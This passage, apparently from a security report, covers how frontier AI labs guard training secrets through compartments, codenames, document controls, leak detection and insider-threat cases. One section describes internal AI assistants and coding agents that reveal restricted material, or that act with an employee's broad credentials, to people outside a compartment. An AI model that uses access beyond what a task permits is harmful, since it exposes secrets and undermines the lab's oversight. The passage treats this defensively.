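Even with all these controls, the complete recipe still exists somewhere, usually in the configuration of the final training run. A lab can reduce this exposure by using the ISL3 measure of combining sensitive parts only when a job runs. The engineer's configuration file would contain a reference, such as "optimizer 7, version 3", instead of the optimizer itself. When the job starts, a build system checks the job's authorization, fetches the part from the restricted repository and puts it into a temporary workspace. The system deletes the assembled version when the job ends.

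The benefit is fewer lasting copies of the complete recipe. An intruder who steals the configuration file gets only a list of references, and one who searches the file system a week later won't find the whole recipe there.

But the recipe exists in full while the job runs, and a large training run can last for months. Anyone who can log in to one of its machines may be able to read the code or the contents of its memory. Profiling tools record which functions take the most time, and a crash can write part of the memory to a file. RAND's framework therefore adds memory protections at the same level, such as encrypting any memory that the machine temporarily moves to disk and disabling hibernation, which saves the entire memory to disk.

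The build system becomes an attractive target because it can fetch every part of the recipe. If one administrator can change its rules, that person can have it assemble the complete recipe. A lab that uses this method should require two people to change the rules and should let the system fetch only the parts each approved job needs. For short experiments that change many times a day, the burden of these checks may outweigh the protection. They make more sense for the final run, when the recipe is complete and rarely changes.

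### AI assistants that cut across compartments

An internal AI assistant can reveal restricted material to someone who never opens a restricted file. Suppose the assistant uses its own service account to search an index of all the company's code. A researcher outside ALPINE asks why recent models train faster, and the assistant finds ALPINE's optimizer and explains it. The repository's log records only that the assistant read the file, as it does every day. The answer carries no compartment label, so the researcher can paste it anywhere. The engineer in the case of OpenAI's hidden recording device allegedly used a staff AI tool to find internal documents.

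To keep an internal AI assistant from revealing restricted material, the lab has to check the user's permissions before the assistant searches, since telling the model to withhold something it has already read is much less reliable. For each question, the assistant should have access only to material that the user may read and the task requires. The lab also needs to check permissions on saved conversations, because an employee who leaves a compartment may still have its secrets in an old chat.

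These checks achieve little in a monorepo that every engineer may read, because the assistant can find in minutes, without breaking any rule, what an employee might never have found by browsing. Coding agents add another risk because they often use an employee's credentials, as Codex did in the Hacktron incident. Avakian told Plumb that security teams should first identify the credential an agent uses and everything that credential can reach. He recommends giving agents their own identities, with short-lived credentials and the narrowest possible permissions.

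Cloud coding assistants run by outside vendors send code to those vendors. At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues prohibit developers who work on sensitive insights from using them. A frontier lab can run its own model instead, but it still has to control what the assistant reads.

### Suppliers that hold part of the pipeline

Labs also rely on other companies for parts of the training process. A company that hosts an experiment tracker may store the settings of every run. A data-labeling company, which hires people to write or judge training examples, needs instructions on what makes a good answer. A competitor that obtained those instructions could learn which weaknesses the lab is trying to fix, even though the labeling company never sees the lab's code.

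OpenAI announced in December 2025 that it would buy Neptune, whose experiment tracker it had been using. Owning the tracker means no independent company has to hold OpenAI's logs, but OpenAI still has to decide which of its employees can read them. A lab can also run tracking software on its own servers without buying the supplier, though the supplier may need to see some of the logs when it helps fix a fault.

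Labeling work is harder to bring in-house because it can require thousands of people with different kinds of expertise. In June 2025, Business Insider reported that Scale AI, a large data-labeling company, had kept confidential material from projects for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Even excellent controls on a lab's own repositories would not have protected instructions stored in those documents. Meta bought a 49 percent stake in Scale the same month, which made it a major owner of a company that also supplied competing labs.

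OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* require suppliers to keep a current list of everyone with access to their systems, use role-based access and review permissions at least quarterly. Each request to use a system that stores OpenAI's data needs approval. Suppliers must also disable a person's credentials within one business day of a transfer or departure. That is reasonably fast, but a contractor who leaves on a Friday afternoon could still have access over the weekend. If a supplier suspects theft, it should disable the person's credentials immediately.

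These requirements control who can use a supplier's systems, but how much can leak from a supplier depends mainly on what the lab sends it. A lab can divide a labeling project among several companies, remove the names of models and internal projects, and withhold the results that show which examples improved the model. Each company still learns what kind of examples the lab is buying and how many. If a lab suddenly orders 50,000 difficult chemistry problems, the supplier can guess that the lab wants its next model to be better at chemistry.

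## Controlling documents, codenames and conversation

A researcher with access to ALPINE's code can describe its main idea on a slide, in a chat message or over lunch, and the repository's permissions can't prevent this. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore consider computer security insufficient on its own. A lab also needs rules for what people write down, what they call it and where they talk about it.

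### Labels, restricted folders and expiring copies

A sensitivity label is a tag on a document, such as "highly restricted, ALPINE". By itself it only warns the reader. To enforce it, a lab can encrypt the document and keep the key on a company server. Whenever someone opens the file, the server checks that they are on ALPINE's list before releasing the key. If a member of ALPINE emails the file to the wrong person, the recipient can't read it. The lab can also let most members read the document but not print or forward it.

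An expiring copy uses the same server, which stops releasing the key after a set date. Dr. Chen might need ALPINE's summary for two weeks while she plans a dataset. If the copy then expires, an intruder who takes over her laptop a year later will find an unreadable file. Expiry protects the summary much less against Dr. Chen herself, who will remember the main point and may have copied it into her notes.

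An author in a hurry tends to pick whichever label lets colleagues comment, so it is safer for each new document to take its folder's label automatically and for the author to give a reason for lowering it. A document that draws on several compartments should get the strictest label among its sources. However, this makes a budget that quotes one number from ALPINE as hard to open as the recipe, and the finance team will soon email the number around without the document. The compartment's owner therefore needs a quick way to approve a lower label.

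File titles in a restricted folder can leak information, because search results and notifications may show them to people who can't open the files. The title "Halving the batch size cut the final error by 5 percent" would give away a result that K2-Horizon's developers needed a series of experiments to find, while "ALPINE results, week 14" would not. The lab should also turn off links that let anyone open a file, because that setting exposed Scale AI's project documents.

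A member of the compartment can still photograph the screen or retype the text. These measures work best against mistakes and stolen accounts.

### Chat at OpenAI and Anthropic

Calvin French-Owen, the former Codex engineer, wrote in 2025 that nearly all communication at OpenAI took place on Slack, a workplace chat service. Entrepreneur's *Here’s What It’s Like to Work at OpenAI* reports his estimate that he received about ten emails in his entire time there. He was on the technical staff from May 2024 to June 2025, according to Thubron, in *Former OpenAI staffer reveals culture of secrecy, speed, and X obsession*. Software that scanned the company's email for secrets would have missed almost everything he and his colleagues wrote to one another.

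Chat also reaches people the writer didn't have in mind, because new members of many channels can read everything posted before they joined. The sender of an email chooses who receives it, and someone who joins the company a month later does not get a copy. If a channel starts with 20 members and gains five a month, 140 people can read its first message after two years. Deleting messages after three months would limit that number to 35.

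This matters most at a fast-growing company. *Reflections on OpenAI* (Willison, 2025) notes that OpenAI grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people during French-Owen's time there, which put him in the top 30 percent by length of service after little more than a year. Many people in a large channel would have been newcomers whom longer-serving members had never met.

Deleting a chat channel's messages may remove the only explanation of why an experiment failed, and another team may then repeat it. A company facing a lawsuit, as OpenAI has several times, also generally has to keep relevant messages. Instead of deleting old messages, a company could move them to an archive that only the compartment's owner and the lawyers can open.

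A sensitive project needs at least a private channel, and preferably a separate workspace with its own administrators and search. But if ALPINE's channel has 12 members and the general machine-learning channel has 800, a researcher whose training run fails at midnight will be tempted to post the settings in the general channel, where someone is more likely to answer. A lab can reduce the temptation by keeping someone in the ALPINE channel on call. It should also check which programs post automatically to the general channel, since a tool that reports failed runs may include their settings.

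French-Owen gave a first-hand account, but he worked mainly on one product and left in mid-2025. The company's statement in AsiaOne that it had restricted access to sensitive work came more than a year later.

Less is public about how Anthropic's staff use chat and documents. Amodei speaks candidly with them about the company's direction but limits knowledge of compute multipliers to those who need it. The two practices are compatible if people discuss strategy where everyone can read it and techniques elsewhere. But some topics involve both, and explaining candidly why a model is late may require mentioning the technique that didn't work.

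### The 2023 forum breach

In early 2023 an intruder entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. Two unnamed people gave this account to The New York Times for a July 2024 story, which The Star republished as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*.

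Executives told staff about the breach at a meeting in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the intruder had stolen no information about customers or partners, and they believed the intruder was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. But a valuable training technique can leak without any customer data being taken, and a private individual can sell or publish it. After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who then worked at OpenAI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to keep its secrets from China and other adversaries. OpenAI later said that it disagreed with many of his claims about its work.

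ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* reports that the breach is not believed to have exposed any algorithms, training data or results. This is hard to reconcile with the theft of design details, unless "algorithms" means the code itself. A competent engineer may be able to reproduce a short technique from a clear description in a forum post.

If the executives were right about the intruder, the attack probably belongs in one of RAND's two lowest classes, and a lab at the second security level should usually be able to stop it. The best defense depends on how the intruder got in, which the published accounts do not explain. If the intruder used one employee's account, a separate channel for each project would have limited the loss to whatever that employee could read, and deleting old messages would have limited it further. If the intruder had an administrator's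 account or exploited a flaw in the forum's software, channel membership might have made no difference. Design details would then have been safe only if they were encrypted with separate keys or kept off the forum.

Labels on the posts would not have deterred a thief, though they might have persuaded some employees to post less. The breach also shows that securing a model does little to protect the insights behind it, since the intruder took design information from OpenAI, apparently without reaching its models.

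### What a codename does

People outside a compartment have to do some of its administrative work. An assistant books its meetings, the finance department pays for its computers, and an administrator adds new members to its access list. A codename lets them do this without learning what the compartment contains. For example, the assistant can schedule "ALPINE weekly", and an engineer can ask to join ALPINE without writing down what the team has discovered.

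A codename should not describe its project, so the safest method is to draw it at random from a list of ordinary words. Themes are risky because an outsider who learned that ALPINE concerned model training could guess that SUMMIT was related. A lab should also avoid reusing a name, because old documents would then seem to be about the new project.

The name of OpenAI's Q\* project revealed too much. Reuters reported on the project in November 2023 and said it could solve some mathematical problems. In reinforcement learning, Q\* is the standard symbol for how good an action is if every later choice is the best one available. Specialists immediately guessed that the project involved reinforcement learning, and o1, the reasoning model that eventually came out of it, did use it. Competitors could infer from the name which field to look in, though it was too vague to reveal the method.

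The name Q\* also gave the press something to ask about. An article from the period, listed in the writer Gwern's public archive of links, was titled "Why Won't OpenAI Say What the Q✱ Algorithm Is?" By July 2024 the project had a better codename, Strawberry, a word unrelated to reasoning or reinforcement learning. Reuters then reported that Strawberry was the new name for Q\* and that the project concerned reasoning, about two months before OpenAI released o1.

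Once outsiders know what a codename stands for, they can also understand old material that contains it. Before the report, an intruder who had copied a year of calendar entries and invoices mentioning Strawberry could have learned only that some project was growing. Afterwards, the same intruder could work out who worked on reasoning models, when the team expanded and how much computing power it bought. A new codename protects only what people write from then on, and even that protection ends if outsiders obtain a document that lists both names. Somebody usually has to write such a document so that the finance department can keep paying the bills.

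Colleagues can work out what a codename refers to from who attends the project's meetings, even if nothing leaks to the press. If all six of a lab's optimizer specialists attend "ALPINE weekly", others at the lab will know roughly what ALPINE is. The lab can hide the guest list from other people's calendars, but it can't easily stop colleagues from seeing the six meet. Conjecture's rule that employees could say only that they were on a secret project avoided some of this, because outsiders heard no name to connect with particular people.

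A codename may also make people careless. Someone who hears "ALPINE halved our training costs" gets no technical detail but learns that such a saving is possible, which is the kind of hint Selsam thought so useful to a competitor.

### Agreements, rooms, whiteboards and travel

Employees usually sign a general confidentiality agreement when they join. RAND recommends an additional compartment-specific agreement from its third security level up, which records who accepted which rules and when. This agreement should refer to the compartment by its codename, because an agreement that described the secret would itself need protection.

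The agreement's main uses are to make clear what members may tell a manager, a spouse or a former colleague, and to give the company grounds to act if someone leaks on purpose. It can't stop anyone from talking. It should also state plainly that members may report crimes and safety problems to the authorities, because otherwise a cautious employee may assume that those reports are forbidden too.

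Sensitive conversations need a soundproof room where outsiders can't listen. The door should open only for people on the compartment's authorization list, and they should leave their phones outside. The booking system should show other employees only that the room is busy. Remote participants need private locations too, because much of the benefit of soundproofing is lost if someone joins from a kitchen table where others can overhear the meeting.

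Automatic transcription can turn a private conversation into a searchable document. If an AI assistant takes notes and sends them to everyone on the invitation, a person who declined the meeting still gets a full account of it. A lab should either turn off transcription in meetings about compartmented work or save the transcript directly to the compartment's restricted folder.

Whiteboards need a similar rule. The last person to leave should wipe the board, but researchers often want to keep a diagram and will photograph it with a phone, which may upload the picture to a personal cloud account. To stop this, the lab has to offer something nearly as quick, such as a company camera that saves to the right folder. Electronic whiteboards may keep a copy after someone erases the screen.

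Border officials in many countries can search a traveler's devices, so a lab can lend traveling staff a laptop that holds only the documents they need for the trip, then wipe it when they return. Phones need as much attention as laptops, because a phone's chat app may give access to every channel its owner belongs to. These rules are much milder than confiscating passports, as DeepSeek reportedly does, but they don't protect what the traveler remembers.

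Secrecy is particularly hard to keep at conferences because researchers attend them to talk about their work. Telling them to say nothing technical will probably fail. A compartment's owner could instead give each attendee a short list of what the lab has already made public, so that they don't have to judge mid-conversation whether a detail is safe.

### The recorder in the conference room

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port on the back of a television. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), people often used the room to discuss proprietary research and product plans.

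Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who had worked as an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with one count of intercepting or trying to intercept spoken communications, which carries up to five years in prison. The allegation has not been tested at trial.

The complaint alleges that he had no authority to enter the room but appeared near it repeatedly in September. About six weeks before the recorder appeared, he allegedly asked an internal AI tool which meeting rooms held six or more people and where external partners usually met (Gioino, 2026, *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*). A court filing says he also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia and to learn which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. According to AsiaOne, he was in regular contact with a Saudi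 royal who had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture.

It is unclear whether the recorder captured anything. Gioino reports that OpenAI could not recover or decrypt any files on the recorder's memory card. OpenAI fired Alfozan and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). That statement does not cover conversations, which a recorder would capture.

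Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held before trial as a flight risk on October 19, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). On November 24, Tse granted him $1 million bail, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

The defense said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors objected that the defense had no basis for assuming the investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). They moved to revoke his release the next day, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that a judge would hear the request on December 3.

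Document controls could not have stopped a recorder from working, because they rely on labels and user accounts, and a microphone can record speech without either. Only executives and their assistants could reserve the room, but a booking rule does not prevent anyone from walking in. If the allegation is true, an unauthorized engineer got in despite any other protections the room had. A badge reader that checked each person against a list would have made entry harder, though a colleague might still have held the door open.

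OpenAI installed a camera in the room only after finding the recorder. The FBI says that the camera filmed Alfozan looking behind the television on October 5. A permanent camera would probably have shown who planted the device, but a camera that can see the whiteboard also records everything on it. Pointing the camera at the door avoids most of that problem. The lab can also inspect the room before important meetings and cover unused USB ports, which can power a hidden device for as long as it stays plugged in.

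Document controls might have made the alleged planning harder. Few engineers would ever need the executives' travel documents. If OpenAI had restricted those documents and made its AI tool check each user's permissions before searching, an engineer's question about meetings with Saudi ministers should have returned nothing. A company can't sensibly hide the size of its meeting rooms, because anyone who books a meeting needs to know it, and an employee looking for the right room to bug could still have found it by watching where the executives went.

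## Detecting leaks and enforcing the rules

OpenAI's staff could find the recorder in the conference room because it was a physical object. An employee who copies a file leaves the original in place, so a lab has to look for signs of the copying in its computer records. Access controls can't detect the copying, because the employee may have permission to open the file.

### How software recognizes a secret

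Data-loss prevention (DLP) software monitors for sensitive data leaving approved systems and can block it. The software must first distinguish a training recipe from the thousands of harmless files that employees send every day, and a lab can combine several methods to do this.

| Method | What the software looks for | Typical mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns | Particular words or formats, such as "ALPINE" or the format of a digital key | Misses a recipe that doesn't mention ALPINE; flags an email about a ski trip |
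| Labels | A tag such as "highly restricted" | Misses files that nobody labeled |
| Fingerprints | Passages that match a protected document | Misses paraphrases and very short extracts |
| Trained classifiers | Resemblance to examples of sensitive documents | Misses unusual secrets; flags ordinary technical writing |

Fingerprinting is the most precise of these methods for documents. The software splits a protected document into overlapping passages of, say, eight words and turns each passage into a short number. When someone sends a file out, the software does the same for that file and compares the two lists of numbers. A 5,000-word document has 4,993 such passages. Changing one word affects at most eight of them, so at least 4,985 would still match.

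The method works much less well on small secrets. Muon's nine lines of pseudocode contain few passages to match, and an engineer who writes them out from memory may not reproduce any of them exactly. If the engineer explains the idea over dinner, the software has nothing to examine. DLP therefore suits bulk copying, where there is a lot of material to recognize and the size of the transfer is a warning, but it offers little protection for secrets like Anthropic's one-line equation.

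A lab can run data loss prevention (DLP) software on laptops to detect files being copied to a USB drive or printed. The software can also inspect uploads and email at the edge of the company's network, though it has to decrypt most of the traffic first. It can also scan storage and chat services for sensitive files in the wrong place, such as a training recipe that anyone with a link can open.

The lab must also decide whether the software should block a suspicious transfer or only record it. Blocking can prevent a leak, but a mistaken block may stop a researcher from sending a file a supplier urgently needs. A lab will probably block only the clearest matches and record the rest, so it will discover any theft among the recorded transfers only after the file has left.

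### Unusual behavior

Behavioral monitoring compares a person's activity with their own past activity and with that of colleagues in similar jobs. eSecurity Planet's *Former Google Engineer Convicted in AI Trade Secret Theft Case* recommends looking for unusual download volumes, access outside working hours and activity that doesn't fit a person's role. If an employee's account normally opens ten files a day and opens 900 one night, an analyst should find out why, even if the software recognizes none of the files.

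Unusual behavior can have many innocent causes. Researchers work at night before a deadline, and someone who has just changed teams opens dozens of unfamiliar files. But a person who leaks only what they read for their job may never do anything unusual.

Compartments make this monitoring more useful. At a company where every engineer may read all the code, hardly any access falls outside a person's role. But if ALPINE has 12 listed members, an attempt by anyone else to open its files is worth asking about.

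### How many alarms are right

Leakers are rare, so even an accurate monitor will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose a lab has 2,000 staff, two of whom leak secrets in a given year, and its monitor catches 80 percent of leakers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. On average, it would flag about 20 innocent people and fewer than two leakers that year.

| Illustration: one year, 2,000 staff | Leakers | Everyone else |
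|---|---|---|
| People | 2 | 1,998 |
| Flagged | 1.6 | About 20 |
| Not flagged | 0.4 | About 1,978 |

The monitor flags about 21.6 people, of whom 1.6 are leakers, so an investigator who treats an alarm as proof of guilt will be wrong about 93 percent of the time. An alarm is still useful because it raises the chance that the flagged person is a leaker from one in 1,000 to about one in 14.

If the monitor caught both leakers, the share of its alarms that are correct would rise only from 7 percent to about 9 percent. Reducing false alarms helps much more. If the monitor wrongly flagged only 0.08 percent of innocent staff, about half its alarms would be correct. A second check can provide part of this improvement. If investigators review each flagged person's files and clear 90 percent of the innocent people but also 10 percent of the leakers, about 42 percent of the remaining cases will be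 real.

A lab can also focus its monitoring on people who are more likely to leak. In *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, the lawyers Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk advise AI companies to monitor valuable employees more closely when they sell equity, interview elsewhere or show signs of resigning. If 200 of the 2,000 staff leave each year and one of the two leakers is among them, about 29 percent of the alarms for that group will be correct. But the extra monitoring doesn't cover the other leaker, and someone who copied files a year before resigning will have finished long before it begins.

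These figures are for people, but monitoring software examines events. The Wire China reports that Google's software for tracking uploads and downloads records six million events a day. If it wrongly flagged one in 100,000, analysts would get 60 false alarms a day, which would take 30 hours to check at half an hour each.

### Tracing a leaked copy

A marked copy can help show where a leaked document came from. At RAND's fourth security level, Dr. Chen's summary of the ALPINE recipe carries a hidden marker that identifies it as hers. One way to make such markers is to choose several places in the text where two wordings are equally good and give each recipient a different combination. Eleven places allow 2,048 combinations, enough to give each of 2,000 employees a unique copy.

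An extract is harder to trace. If a newspaper prints a passage that includes only six of the 11 places where the wording varies, about 31 of the 2,000 employees will have the same combination. A paraphrase may contain none of the original wording. The lab also has to vary only the prose and not the settings, because a wrong learning rate could ruin somebody's training run.

The marker identifies the copy, not the person who leaked it. An intruder may have taken the document from Dr. Chen's account, or Dr. Chen may have left a printout in a meeting room. Investigators should compare the marker with the access records before they accuse her.

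Labs can also track files derived from restricted material. A researcher may copy a page from ALPINE's repository into a report, export the report in another format and then rename it. Tracking software records each step and carries the original label forward, so the lab can list everything that came from the page. The software may identify the final file even if it never mentions ALPINE. But in a busy lab, the chain can become so long that half the company's documents carry the strictest label.

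### Linwei Ding and Google

A criminal case against a Google engineer gives the most detailed public account of how such safeguards performed at an AI developer. Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to work on software for its supercomputing data centers, and the job gave him access to confidential documents about its AI chips and the software that combines thousands of them into one system. These secrets concerned infrastructure rather than training methods, but a lab would use much the same tools to protect either.

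The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes Google's safeguards at length:

- Guards, cameras and badge readers protected the buildings, and only some employees could enter certain floors.
- A DLP system monitored and logged certain transfers to and from the network. Google also logged uploads to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox.
- Employees needed two-factor authentication, and the network checked the identity of each device.
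- Software and human analysts reviewed a database of badge use and logins. If someone's badge and account appeared in different places, the security team was supposed to receive an "Impossible Location Signal".
- Google automatically limited network access for employees traveling to China, North Korea and Iran.
- Only employees with related duties could open certain sensitive information, including the secrets in the case.
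- Employees signed confidentiality agreements and took security training.

Prosecutors had reason to describe these measures favorably, because they had to show that Google had protected its secrets. Even so, the list is substantial and roughly what a security consultant would recommend.

According to the indictment, Ding uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 21, 2022, and May 2, 2023. Google did not notice any of the uploads during that time. The Wire China reports that he uploaded 129 files on the first day. During this period he was also negotiating with a Chinese startup, which offered him a job as chief technology officer, and he later founded his own company in China.

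Google's monitoring did raise an alarm in December 2023, after Ding uploaded another 66 files while he was in China. Some contained information about employees, so the security team suspected he might be planning to leave and recruit colleagues. An investigator, Bradley Fuller, questioned him by video on December 8. Fuller closed the case after Ding denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted all the confidential material he held.

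Three weeks later, someone outside Google told the company that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a startup. Investigators then searched his past network activity and found the earlier uploads. Google had the evidence all along, and a similar search on December 8 would probably have found it. The Next Web's article *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* is therefore only partly right that the company detected the theft.

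At the trial, Matt Linton of Google's security team explained that the software had missed the earlier copying because the copies had lost the identifying details it relied on, such as the author and the original folder. Tracking derived files might have helped, since it records the act of copying regardless of what the copy looks like. Counting the files sent to a personal account might also have helped, but Ding used Google's own cloud service, so Google would have had to distinguish personal accounts from the company accounts its staff use all day.

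The location check also failed. According to The Wire China, Google did not flag that Ding's laptop was in China while a colleague was scanning his badge at the office in California. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former defense official, called Google's work on insider threats "horrific". That may be harsh, since a thousand uploads in a year would be about one in two million of the events Google's software records. But Google already knew whose activity to check when it closed the December case without searching the logs, so the volume of events does not explain that decision.

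Google suspended Ding's network access within about an hour of getting the tip, but did not fully lock his laptop until the following morning, after he had deleted thousands of files from it. The files were still in his personal account, where the FBI found them in January 2024. A lab that suspects theft should lock the employee's account and devices at the same time. It should also keep its logs somewhere the employee cannot reach, and for long enough to trace old uploads. Ding's first uploads were 19 months old when Google found them, so a company that deleted its logs after a year would have had no record of the first seven months.

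A jury convicted Ding on January 29, 2026, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage And Theft*. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the documents to anyone else. In June, Judge Vince Chhabria refused to acquit him of all charges or order a new trial, but postponed ruling on the espionage counts, which he threw out in August. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his finding that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that Ding intended to give it any secrets.

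The seven theft convictions stood. On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Reports differ on the fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives $25,000. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

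More than four years passed between the first upload and the sentencing. Punishment may deter other employees, but it comes too late to protect a technique that will be obsolete in six months.

### Leak investigations at OpenAI

An outside tip exposed Ding, and a lab may likewise learn of a leak from the news. According to a press report, OpenAI's security staff use a version of ChatGPT to match news stories to the employees who had access to the information in them. A person could do this by listing the facts in a story, finding the internal documents that contain them and checking who could open those documents. An AI model can do it much faster, particularly at a company that has kept most of its discussions in chat.

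The result is a list of people who could have known something, which is weaker evidence than it may appear. Suppose a story contains three facts, and the company finds that 300 employees could have read the first, 150 the second, 80 the third, and only six all three. If one employee read all three facts in company documents and gave them to the reporter, that employee is one of the six. If three employees each supplied one fact, all six may be innocent. The Financial Times cited several people for its story about OpenAI's tents, so the second possibility is realistic. An employee may also have heard a fact in conversation without opening the document.

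This kind of tool also creates a risk, because it has to search every compartment to investigate a leak from any one of them, and its operators could learn secrets from every part of the company. The lab should count them among the few people with complete knowledge and record what they search for. The tool also will not find a thief who sells a recipe privately, because there is no news story to start from.

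In 2025, OpenAI changed its insider-risk team, which works to keep details such as model weights from reaching outsiders. The Information reported that OpenAI had dismissed some of the team's members. Zafar's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft* reports that OpenAI confirmed the changes and said it needed to adapt to a wider range of threats as it grew. That reason is plausible, but outsiders can't tell from it whether the team became stronger or weaker. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over confidentiality.

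### Why the law rewards restrictions

A second reason to restrict access and keep records is that a court may later ask what a company did to protect its secrets. Under the main American statute, information is a trade secret only if it has economic value because others don't know it and its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. Fisher Phillips' *Google Engineer Who Stole AI Trade Secrets Gets Guilty Verdict* describes the second requirement as basic, good-faith protection. A company that lets everyone read a valuable technique and never tells them it is confidential could lose the right to sue when somebody takes it.

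Ding's lawyers used this requirement in his defense. According to Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026), they told the jury that more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the 105 documents in the case. Some of the documents had no confidentiality notice, and some of the information was already public in patents. One of the lawyers said of Google's confidentiality ratings that "no one seemed to know what the system was."

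This is hard to reconcile with the indictment, which says Google let only employees whose duties related to the secrets see them. Both accounts could be partly true, since a document open to everyone may repeat details from a restricted one. The jury still convicted Ding after about three hours. Fisher Phillips reports that the court considered Google's measures reasonable.

Trade-secret law requires much less than need-to-know. A company can meet the legal standard with confidentiality agreements, badges, logs and some restrictions on access, and still have files that most of its staff can read, so winning a trade-secret case is poor evidence that a lab's compartments work.

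Stricter controls could still help a lab in court. The jury had to consider each alleged secret separately, and Ding's lawyers later said that it had not found 97 of the 112 proven, which would leave 15, according to MLex's *Former Google AI engineer files reply in support of new trial* (2026). The jury may have rejected the others for various reasons, but a labeled document with a short access list is easier to defend as a secret than an unlabeled one on the company intranet. The list shows that the owner meant to restrict the information, and an access log shows who opened the document and when.

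Counihan and colleagues also recommend that companies recover a departing employee's devices, check the security logs and require a sworn statement that the employee has kept nothing. The log check matters most for finding a theft. Ding signed such a statement while he still held more than 1,000 files. A false statement may help prove dishonesty later, but an investigator shouldn't close a case just because the employee has signed one.

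### xAI, Xuechen Li and OpenAI

When an employee takes secrets to a competitor, the former employer's records can show what the employee took but not what happened to it afterward. This difference was central to xAI's litigation. xAI accused Xuechen Li, a former engineer, of taking its secrets, and it also sued OpenAI for allegedly poaching employees and encouraging them to steal confidential information, including source code.

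OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that xAI had not alleged that OpenAI itself acquired, used or even knew about the secrets. Judge Rita Lin agreed in February 2026. She wrote that xAI might have claims against a couple of its former employees, but that it had alleged no facts indicating that OpenAI induced them to steal anything or that they used stolen secrets once they worked at OpenAI (order quoted in MLex, *OpenAI wins dismissal of xAI trade secret US lawsuit*, 2026).

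Lin gave xAI until March 17 to file a better complaint. She refused its request for six months to investigate, saying that it should have established the facts before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). On June 15 she dismissed the new complaint and did not allow another. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports her reasoning that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging them to steal trade secrets.

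Neither dismissal depended on how well xAI had protected its secrets. Even excellent access logs would not have filled the gap in its case, because they would have recorded what employees did at xAI, not what OpenAI did.

The June ruling matters most for secrets that people remember. Labs hire experienced researchers partly for what they learned elsewhere, and an ordinary conversation about past work can easily come close to a former employer's methods. Ding told a business partner that once he had left Google, confidentiality rules covered its documents but not his knowledge. That overstates an employee's freedom, because a memorized technique can still be a trade secret. But without a copied file, a former employer will find it much harder to show what the employee passed on.

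If the case had continued, xAI would have had to prove that OpenAI used the secrets. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* predicts that this will be among the hardest questions in such cases. A stolen training trick may leave no visible sign in a finished model, and a competitor could have discovered the same trick independently. The evidence would be in the competitor's code and experiment logs, which the accuser can usually see only if a judge lets the case proceed far enough.

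Companies that hire from competitors also have reason to keep good records. Counihan and colleagues advise these companies to have new employees confirm that they have brought no confidential material. If a lab's experiment logs also record how its researchers developed a technique, the lab can answer an accusation of theft with dated evidence. It then has to keep those logs for years and restrict who can read them.

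## What siloing costs research

Restricting who can read an experiment log protects it from theft but also keeps it from colleagues who might have learned from it. A silo is a team that shares little of its work with the rest of the company, either for security or because nobody has arranged it. Silos make research slower and more expensive, but much of the loss is hard to see because nobody records the ideas researchers would have had if they had read another team's results.

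### How restrictions slow research

Duplicated experiments are the easiest loss to count. Suppose five teams each plan 20 experiments, and eight of those experiments are common to all five. If the teams can read one another's logs, the lab needs to run only 68 experiments: the eight common ones and 12 more from each team. If they can't, it runs all 100, 32 of which are duplicates. Failed ideas are especially likely to be repeated, because a successful technique eventually goes into a model, while a failure may be recorded only in the team's log. Some repetition is useful as a check, but a lab would prefer to choose which results to check.

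Waiting for approval slows research most when each experiment depends on the one before. A researcher who completes one experiment a day can finish 20 in a month of 20 working days, but only 13 if each also requires half a day's wait for permission. Working on several questions at once recovers some of the lost time. Under very strict security, a second person may also have to inspect every command that accesses the model weights, and researchers on an isolated network can't look anything up online.

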